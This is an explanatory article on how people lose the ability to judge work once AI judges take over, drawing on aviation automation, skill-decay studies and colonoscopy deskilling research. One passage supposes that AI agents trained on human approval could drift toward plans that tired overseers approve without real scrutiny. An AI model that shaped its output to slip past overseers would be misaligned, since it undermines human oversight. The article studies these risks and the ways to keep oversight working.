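# Loss of human evaluative skill when judging is handed to AI, and whether the handover can be reversed

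## What is the argument that handing judgment to AI may be irreversible?

AI systems do a growing share of the judging in organisations, such as reviewing code changes, grading essays, looking for tumours on scans and checking accounts. A system is an AI judge when the organisation acts on its verdict and no person reaches a verdict of their own. A category of judgment is the class of similar verdicts that an AI judge takes over, such as grading code changes or reading screening mammograms. Some researchers argue that this handover may be hard or even impossible to undo, because people who stop judging lose the ability to judge, and an organisation needs that ability both to check the AI judge and to replace it.

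A made-up but ordinary case shows how the handover could become irreversible. A software company has twelve engineers. Until two years ago, a second engineer had to approve every code change, and each engineer read about ten changes a week. Then the company installed an AI reviewer that was quick and mostly right, and within a few months the engineers had stopped reading one another's changes. In the third year, a customer reports that he can open other customers' invoices. The engineers trace the fault to a change that the AI reviewer approved, and by the end of the week they have found four more like it. The AI reviewer has approved about 12,000 changes, and the company doesn't know how many are bad or who should review new ones in the meantime. Five of the engineers joined after the switch and have never reviewed a change, and the other seven haven't reviewed one for two years.

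Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider a similar situation. The checking service goes down, or the software changes so much that nobody has validated the checker on it, and company policy names experienced staff as the fallback. They ask what evidence the company has that these people can still spot the errors that matter, since naming them in a process diagram doesn't show that they can.

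### The four claims

The argument has four steps, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Delegation removes practice. Once the AI judge gives the verdicts, people make far fewer judgments of their own. The claim fails wherever people go on judging at something like the old rate, for instance because the organisation has them judge cases independently while the AI's verdict still decides the outcome (shadow judging). It also fails if reading and checking the AI's verdicts exercises the same ability.
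2. Lost practice lowers evaluative skill, meaning the ability to tell good work from bad in that category. To refute this, someone would have to switch the AI off a few years after a handover, test the people who used to judge, and find them as good as they were, or as good as colleagues elsewhere who never stopped.
3. Lower skill weakens auditing. To audit an AI judge is to check a sample of its verdicts and estimate how often and how it errs, and the auditor's own mistakes go straight into the estimate. The claim is wrong if people who have lost skill can still produce good estimates by other means. They might wait to see which approved changes cause trouble, plant known faults and count how many the AI judge passes, or spend a day on a case where an ordinary reviewer had ten minutes.
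4. The organisation therefore cannot take the task back, even when it has good reason to. A few organisations that did take such a task back, at a price they could bear and before the failures did serious harm, would refute this as a general rule.

The claims about auditing and about taking the task back both depend on the loss of skill, but they are more independent than they look. In the example, a customer's complaint revealed the fault without an audit, but the company is still stuck because it has nobody to do the reviewing. A company with weak audits and no such complaint never learns that it has a reason to take the task back.

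The claim that people "cannot" take judgment back from AI can also be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, taking the task back is slow and expensive. A company might have to hire two reviewers from another firm, retrain its own people and ship less for half a year. In the strong sense, taking it back is impossible because nobody is left who has the skill or can teach it. A single firm can usually hire skilled people as long as other firms still employ human judges, so the strong reading makes sense mainly for a whole profession that hands over judgment at about the same time. Formal models of permanent dependence are meant to derive the strong reading, while most everyday worry is about the weak one.

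### From control rooms to AI agents

The worry is much older than AI judges. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process industries in which computers were taking over the routine control of plants. Designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability to do either.

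Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and an inexperienced operator makes a process swing back and forth around its target instead of moving it there smoothly in a few steps. People also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether their actions worked, so classroom teaching could not supply it. The people monitoring automated plants in her day were former manual operators, and she suspected that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation could not be expected to have.

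Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She saw a deeper difficulty when a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, since it is then unclear by what standard a human can decide that the computer's decisions are acceptable. This objection applies even more directly to AI judges than to plant controllers, since judging is all an AI judge does.

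Bainbridge did not say that the loss was permanent. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, though she pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce faults no one has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in human training, even though they rarely need a human and so make that training look unnecessary.

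Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps, such as editing files or running code, with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and its users have to approve one step after another, so they tire and begin to approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting results, and the abilities that approval requires weaken. Newcomers may never build those abilities. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

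Mitchell and colleagues add one mechanism that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often train AI models on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour plans that are easy to skim and approve, and overseers will then scrutinise even less. Their lapses might therefore alter the agent, whereas an operator's lapses in a chemical plant did not alter the controller. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have no measurements of it. Their position paper draws together other people's findings, many of which are about inattention and excessive trust and provide little evidence about lost skill.

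They also take up the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their best reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which is harder to do well. The rest of their reply is weaker. It relies on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treat that study as suggestive at most, because it had 54 participants, it has not passed peer review, and other researchers have published a critique of its analysis. Mitchell and colleagues barely address the fourth claim. They recommend regular work without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. These are mainly ways to keep a skill, and they don't show whether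 an organisation that has already lost one can get it back, or how long that would take.

In Gan and Gan's model, even a careful manager can let human skill decline. Skill always reduces errors, but it reduces them less when the automated checker is good, so an hour of practice makes little difference in an ordinary week. A manager who wants the lowest expected cost will pay for fewer hours of practice, knowing that the staff will do worse when the checker fails. The reserve, meaning the human judging ability available at that moment, can therefore shrink because the checker improved.

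### What counts as losing the skill

Gan and Gan distinguish execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is judging whether it is correct and fit for use. The irreversibility argument concerns evaluation, whereas much public worry about AI and skill concerns execution, and the two may not rise and fall together. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the feel for what a contract leaves out. But this lawyer evaluates contracts all day, so the example works only if the ability to evaluate depends on continued practice in drafting, for which the article offers no evidence. In the software company, if the engineers still write code, that practice may preserve some of their reviewing skill.

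A workforce can lose a skill in two ways. Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill through lack of practice, and it threatens the seven older engineers. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because AI does the work they would have learned it from. The five newer engineers have this problem, as did Bainbridge's later generations of operators. Testing the same people before and after the handover can reveal deskilling but not never-skilling, because newcomers have no earlier results to compare. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing one intake of staff with another. Never-skilling is more serious for the fourth claim, because the older engineers will eventually leave.

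Several other problems can look like skill loss. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, and it can affect people whose skills are intact. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors in around 55% of the relevant scenarios because they trusted the automation and did not check the instruments that would have revealed the problem. Attention lapses during long, dull sessions, but it recovers after a rest. A person may also lack context. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who has not followed a codebase for months may likewise miss a fault at first but find it a few days later, after catching up.

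The way to separate these is to hide the AI's verdict or switch the system off, give people time to settle in, and measure their unaided performance. If it is as good as it ever was, the trouble was bias, inattention or missing context, and the organisation can take the task back fairly quickly. If it stays low, they have lost skill. Only that second result supports the case for irreversibility, but much of the evidence people cite in this debate is about bias. Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study has received attention because it measured how well doctors did without AI after a period of working with it.

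### Measuring a judge

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, passing a faulty case or flagging a sound one. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags. Neither is a measure of skill by itself, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

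d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. The formula is based on a model in which each case seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags everything above some threshold of suspicion. The suspicion levels for sound cases form one bell curve, those for faulty cases form another of the same width, and d' is the distance between the two peaks.

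A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who guesses flags faulty and sound cases equally often, so their d' is 0. If lack of practice lowered the reviewer's d' to 1.0 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the reviewer would catch about 26% of errors.

The index also helps avoid the common mistake of treating a higher detection rate as greater skill. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, staff who have lost their checker detect 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if the organisation tolerates false alarms on 20% of sound cases. Their d' is about 0.86 both times, so they have become no better at telling faulty work from sound. They catch more errors because they flag more of everything, and someone has to sort through the extra flags.

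Suppose the software company samples 1,000 of the AI reviewer's approvals, of which 20 are faulty, and gives them to an engineer whose d' is still 1.645. At the same threshold, the engineer flags 10 of the faulty changes and 49 of the sound ones. A manager who assumed every flag was correct would put the AI reviewer's error rate at 5.9% when it is really 2%, and would still not know about the other 10 faults. Twenty faulty cases are also too few to measure the engineer's hit rate precisely, because the standard error on a hit rate of 50% is then about 11 percentage points. This is one reason to plant enough known faults (seeded errors) among the real cases.

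### How a judge's skill forms and fades

What a person stands to lose by handing judgment to AI depends on how they acquired their skill. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for real skill. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relations between what the judge can observe and what turns out to be the case. The judge must also be able to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. People who forecast political events decades ahead do not meet the first condition.

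When AI does the judging, people lose practice cases, and the feedback they still get can mislead them. An engineer who forms an opinion on a code change and then looks up the AI's verdict learns to agree with the AI. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for settings in which feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. If an AI judge systematically misses certain faults, people who learn from its verdicts are in a wicked environment for those faults, and they may not notice. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, so a manager would learn little by asking staff whether they could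 still do the job.

The standard reference on how fast unused skills fade is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 53 articles. In the typical study, researchers trained people on a task, tested them at once, and tested them again after a period without any use. Across all intervals, performance fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations. Cognitive tasks faded more than physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and tasks scored on accuracy faded about three times as much as tasks scored on speed (1.00 against 0.32). Judging is cognitive work that matters mainly for its accuracy, so both results suggest that it is vulnerable to decay. The loss was only slightly smaller when the test asked people to recognise something (0.85) than when they had to recall it (0.96). Recognising is closer to evaluating and recalling is closer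 to producing, so this result gives little support to the idea that evaluative skill lasts after productive skill fades, though a memory test is a rough stand-in for either.

These figures are weaker evidence about the effects of using AI judges than their precision suggests. About 88% of the data points came from laboratories. Half came from gaps of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The loss also did not grow steadily with time. It was 1.52 after one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the studies used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, which are important for reading scans. Most participants had also learned something recently and then stopped using it entirely, whereas an engineer with ten years of reviewing experience still sees code every day.

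Later work addresses some of this. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 effect sizes, treats the length of disuse as a continuous variable. Without use, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The accuracy result agrees with Arthur and colleagues. However, the meta-analysis covers only skills that involve movement, so the 6.5-month figure does not carry over to code review or essay grading. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research on workplace training, also links greater decay to longer disuse and heavier cognitive demands.

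Margondai and colleagues collect evidence on the other side. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Another, of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This evidence counts against a general law that tools weaken minds. It counts less against the claim that people lose a trained ability they no longer exercise, since the studies of older adults did not test whether anyone could still do a particular job unaided. Margondai and colleagues also suggest that generative AI might differ from a calculator because it takes over composing thoughts as well as arithmetic, though they call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

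Finally, some human judges had little skill to lose. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants and photo interpreters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, personnel selectors, college admissions officers and court judges. They also cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing the judgment of clinicians and other professionals with a formula or statistical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the humans did better in 8. Where human judgment is weak, a handover may raise accuracy and destroy little skill, and Kahneman and Klein favour it outright for approving personal loans. They still want people to supervise the algorithm in case conditions change, but those supervisors would have to rely on outcomes such as actual defaults, because their own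 judgment of applications was never very accurate. Skill often varies within a profession. Auditors may judge "hard" data such as accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well, so an accounting firm that gave both tasks to an AI judge would mainly risk losing its skill with hard data.

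## What happened to pilots' skills once cockpits were automated?

Airline pilots are more like the older engineers in the software company than the participants in most laboratory studies of skill decay are. The pilots spent years mastering a skill, then stayed on to supervise the machine that took over most of the work. Researchers can also measure pilots' unaided performance by switching off the automation in a simulator.

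An airliner automates flying in layers. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and determines the next turn. The flight director is a display that shows which way to move the controls, and the autopilot and autothrottle move them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). Because pilots can switch off each layer separately, researchers can test how well pilots control the aircraft independently of how well they know where it is and what should happen next.

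### Hand-flying held up better than navigating

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full-motion simulator at NASA for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

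The pilots Casner and colleagues tested mostly flew well by hand. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. On the way to the airport, pilots flying from basic instruments missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With full automation they missed 4 speeds and 1 altitude, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. During that manoeuvre they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

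The pilots did worse at navigation when they had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons and paper charts, without the flight management computer. None of them had kept up this skill. They still knew how to work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and reached it. The errors came later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

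Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that normally warns pilots of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. This part of the study is the closest to judging, because the pilots had to decide whether their instrument readings were right.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
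| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots remarked on the fault in 47 of 48 cases, but in a quarter of them they didn't look at the other instruments that could have confirmed it. All five who skipped that check when the altimeter was at fault then strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they had the problem under control. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

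Judging depends mainly on the abilities these pilots struggled with. A code reviewer has to keep a picture of the system in mind, notice when something does not fit, look for independent evidence and work out the cause. If aviation is a guide, a reviewer who is out of practice may still sense that a change looks odd but be less likely to open the other files and find out why. The parallel is weaker for work such as reading scans, which relies heavily on trained perception, because instrument scanning was one of the skills the pilots kept.

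Other research also suggests that manual skills survive a lack of practice better than cognitive skills do. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the same distinction.

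However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. They had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft and no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand, so their results cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. Navigating by beacon may be harder than holding a course, and pilots of an earlier generation might have made some of the same mistakes.

Inattention is another possible explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the skill of doing it themselves. But pilots whose minds wander during a simulator session may make more errors that day even if their skill is intact, and one session cannot separate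 the two explanations.

Later writers have treated the study as stronger evidence than it is. An FAA seminar document cites it for the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice, though the study tested pilots only once and so could not measure how quickly skills decline. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, write that 38–44% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks, and treat 38% as the share of ability that pilots lose over about 20 years of autopilot use. The figures appear to come from two of the eight navigation tasks, which six and seven of the 16 pilots failed, respectively. Park and colleagues assume that nearly all pilots would once have passed, which nobody measured. They use the 38% to derive a forgetting rate of 0.2% a month for their model of permanent dependence. The same method gives about 0.03% a month if based on the beacon-tuning task, which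 one pilot failed, and about 1.2% if based on making any navigation error, as 15 of the 16 did.

### Recent practice mattered more than experience

Studies with larger samples have compared pilots who differ in how much they fly by hand. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. He and three colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2010. Each pilot flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, and then had to abandon the landing. An examiner rated 78% as flying to the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but weak. All 66 had just passed their annual proficiency check, so the test probably understated how much pilots' ability varies.

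The pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The number of approaches ranged from none to ten, and its correlation with variation in speed was −0.436 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences in speed control. Total experience, which ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours, did not correlate with any measure of how well the pilots flew. Ebbatson computed 74 measures of performance, and recent practice correlated significantly with 12 of them, where chance alone would produce about four. Most of the 12 describe how the pilots moved the controls, and only two, for altitude and airspeed, describe how accurately the aircraft flew.

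These results do not show that practice caused the better flying. Pilots can often choose when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often. Ebbatson notes that pilots' attitudes to risk probably affect how much they practise.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) largely avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose rosters gave them different amounts of practice. The airline's crew-scheduling department randomly selected 126 pilots from its short-haul Airbus A320 and long-haul A340 fleets. The pilots flew a ten-minute simulator approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without autopilot or flight director, and the researchers measured how far they drifted from the ideal path. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 2.4 for long-haul first officers and 3.5 for long-haul captains.

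The long-haul pilots flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The long-haul captains averaged 14,969 flying hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers. Even the long-haul first officers would make about seven landings in 90 days at their monthly rate. US rules require three takeoffs and landings in that period, so that minimum would not have prevented the gap in accuracy.

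Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge a flaw in the comparison in their follow-up, *Stirring the Pot* (2018). Long-haul pilots fly a different aircraft, the A340, which may account for some of the gap. They think this is unlikely to matter much for precision, since Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. They also found a difference in style. On the vertical path, 78% of short-haul pilots kept making small corrections, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots, who were more inclined to leave a steady error alone.

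These results seem to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand-flying is "largely intact", and a study by Gillen (2010), an airline pilot, conflicts with it more sharply. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article. Much of the disagreement comes from how skill was measured. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations big enough to matter in operation, while the others measured small losses of precision or held pilots to an examination standard, so a pilot could fall short on those stricter measures and still fly safely.

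Pilots' opinions of their own skills are inconclusive. The pilots in Gillen's study believed they had kept a high degree of skill, while 77% of those in Ebbatson's thought automation had eroded theirs.

### Regulators advised practice but did not measure it

The FAA responded in January 2013 with a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), which encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. It had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly (quoted in AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*). The business aviation association NBAA (2013) summarised the advice as hand-flying when the workload is low, including in some cruise flight. Later that year, a government and industry working group also recommended giving pilots opportunities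 to practise flying by hand.

Pilots had reasons to hesitate before flying by hand. Ebbatson's thesis describes an Airbus A321 crew that chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select a mode on the flight computer, drifted above the correct path and continued on basic instruments. The speed fell too low and the tail struck the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate. Pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed called the choice of whether to fly by hand a "catch 22", because switching the automation off risks an error and leaving it on risks losing the skill.

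*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a January 2016 report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, examined what the FAA had done. Gan and Gan highlight two of its findings. The FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who train to use and monitor automation also stay proficient at flying by hand, and three years after advising more practice, it was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. An organisation with an AI judge could make the same mistake by telling its staff to keep reviewing some work themselves without recording how much they review.

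Since then, regulators have continued to issue recommendations rather than requirements. In a later alert, the FAA asks airlines to include the alert's content in their operating policies, ground training and proficiency checks, and cites Casner and colleagues' study. EASA, the European regulator, reissued its 2013 bulletin as *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which refers to the FAA's November 2022 guidance on managing the flight path. The bulletin's recommendations are still not mandatory.

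According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the official reports on the crashes of Air France 447, Asiana 214 and Colgan Air 3407 exposed inadequate manual flying after too little recent practice and training. Accident reports are poor evidence of how common this problem is, because investigators seldom study flights that out-of-practice pilots completed safely.

### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

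Pilots have better conditions for keeping a skill than most people who judge for a living. When a pilot drifts off course, the instruments show it within seconds, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty code change may hear about it months later or never. Pilots also train in certified simulators and face regular tests, and the pilots Ebbatson studied still flew an average of three approaches a month by hand. The engineers in the software company review nothing, and nobody tests them. If skills fade even among pilots, they probably fade more among evaluators like those engineers, though this is an inference that no aviation study tested.

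Evaluators have more time than pilots. A pilot whose instruments fail has to cope immediately, with whoever is in the cockpit. A reviewer who is out of practice can often spend a day on one change, ask a colleague or hold a release back, so a loss of fluency that is dangerous in an aircraft may only slow the reviewer down.

The aviation studies also provide little evidence about never-skilling. All the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

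Flying can become safer even as pilots lose skill. NBAA credits automation with helping to improve both safety and precision, though it also reports the worry about hand-flying. If, to use invented numbers, automation prevents 50 serious errors per million flights and pilots' weaker skills add 5, there are 45 fewer errors overall. An airline that went back to hand-flying to save the skill would then have more serious errors, but it might remove some of the 5 by keeping the automation and giving its pilots more practice. The same could hold for an AI judge that is much more accurate than the people it replaced. But airlines kept trained pilots on board while they automated, so we cannot tell from their safety record how an automated system performs once nobody is left who can take over.

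## What has AI assistance done to the unaided judgment of doctors and radiologists?

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have scores from before they worked with automation, unlike the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator. The doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

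The AI in the colonoscopy studies marks anything in the camera's picture that looks like a growth. The doctor decides whether each mark is right and still has to find whatever the software misses, so the software is not an AI judge. The doctors also examine patients every day, whereas the engineers in the software company stopped reviewing altogether. If doctors lose skill even under these conditions, people who stop judging entirely will probably lose more, but finding no loss among doctors would tell us little about a full handover.

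### Detection without AI fell at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which ran the software on some dates and not on others. They compared diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the switch, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

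| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, though four doctors improved.

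Doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on than they had before anyone used it, though that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02). One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British service for science journalists, that the study "indicates that AI still spots more cancers overall", so some people might not mind if doctors put in less effort. Whether doctors should keep a skill that software does better is partly a question of cost, but these figures don't show that the software improved on the doctors' original rate, only on the lower rate they later had without it. The 14 cancers that Budzyń and colleagues report all came from examinations without AI.

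The 25.3% is also surprisingly low. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used such software and 36.7% when they didn't, a relative gain of 21%. The same relative gain on the original Polish rate would have produced about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software, possibly a decline in the doctors' skill or a change in their patients.

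### The patients may have changed as well

A detection rate depends on how many patients have an adenoma and how many of those cases the doctor catches. If 40% of the Polish patients had an adenoma before the software arrived, the doctors would have caught 71% of these cases to reach the observed rate of 28.4%. The rate would drop to 22.4% if the doctors began to catch only 56%, or if they still caught 71% but only 31.5% of patients had an adenoma. Only the share caught, the hit rate, reflects skill, and Budzyń and colleagues could not calculate it because nobody knows how many cases the doctors missed.

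The measured differences between patients do not explain the fall in detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should raise it. Adjusting for both changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. Detection also fell in every category of referral, though each category was too small to give a reliable result.

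Other differences are harder to rule out. The reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients, and detection rates vary widely with it. In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), endoscopists found growths of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of patients with symptoms.

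Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These figures exclude the screening examinations that the suspension had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have changed much less, and they may not have been more tired or rushed. A more serious concern than workload is that patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the centres' usual patients. The study did not include Polish centres that went through the suspension without adopting the software, which would have made a useful comparison.

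Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks some confounding probably remains after the researchers' adjustments. She also points out that they had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurried would miss more adenomas without having lost any skill. She adds that detection was low throughout, at 25.7% of examinations without AI compared with an American target of 35%, so the results may not carry over to stronger clinics.

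Chance may have exaggerated the fall at the two centres that started highest, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. The rates at the other two fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Each centre contributed only about 200 examinations to the earlier period, and a centre that does unusually well over so few cases will tend to do worse in the next batch. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but also suggest that doctors with lower rates had less skill to lose. Regression to the mean would not by itself explain why rates fell at all four centres.

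Another result fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in doctors. If the doctors had become less observant, they should have missed more patients with a single adenoma and also found fewer adenomas in patients with several. But among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. The margin of error is about a third of an adenoma in either direction, so this is only a hint. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, also hardly changed. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, so if they did miss more growths, they mostly missed less dangerous ones.

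### Critics disagreed about what the doctors had lost

In a letter the journal published in December 2025, Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, argued that the damage could be wider than the adenoma rate suggests. Budzyń and colleagues had not counted sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and also lead to some cancers. Levartovsky and Kopylov also cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when the software was on. They worried that doctors were waiting for marks to appear instead of searching the bowel systematically, and that trainees might never learn to search well. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues agreed that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, because these take more mental effort to detect, but said that nobody had tested this.

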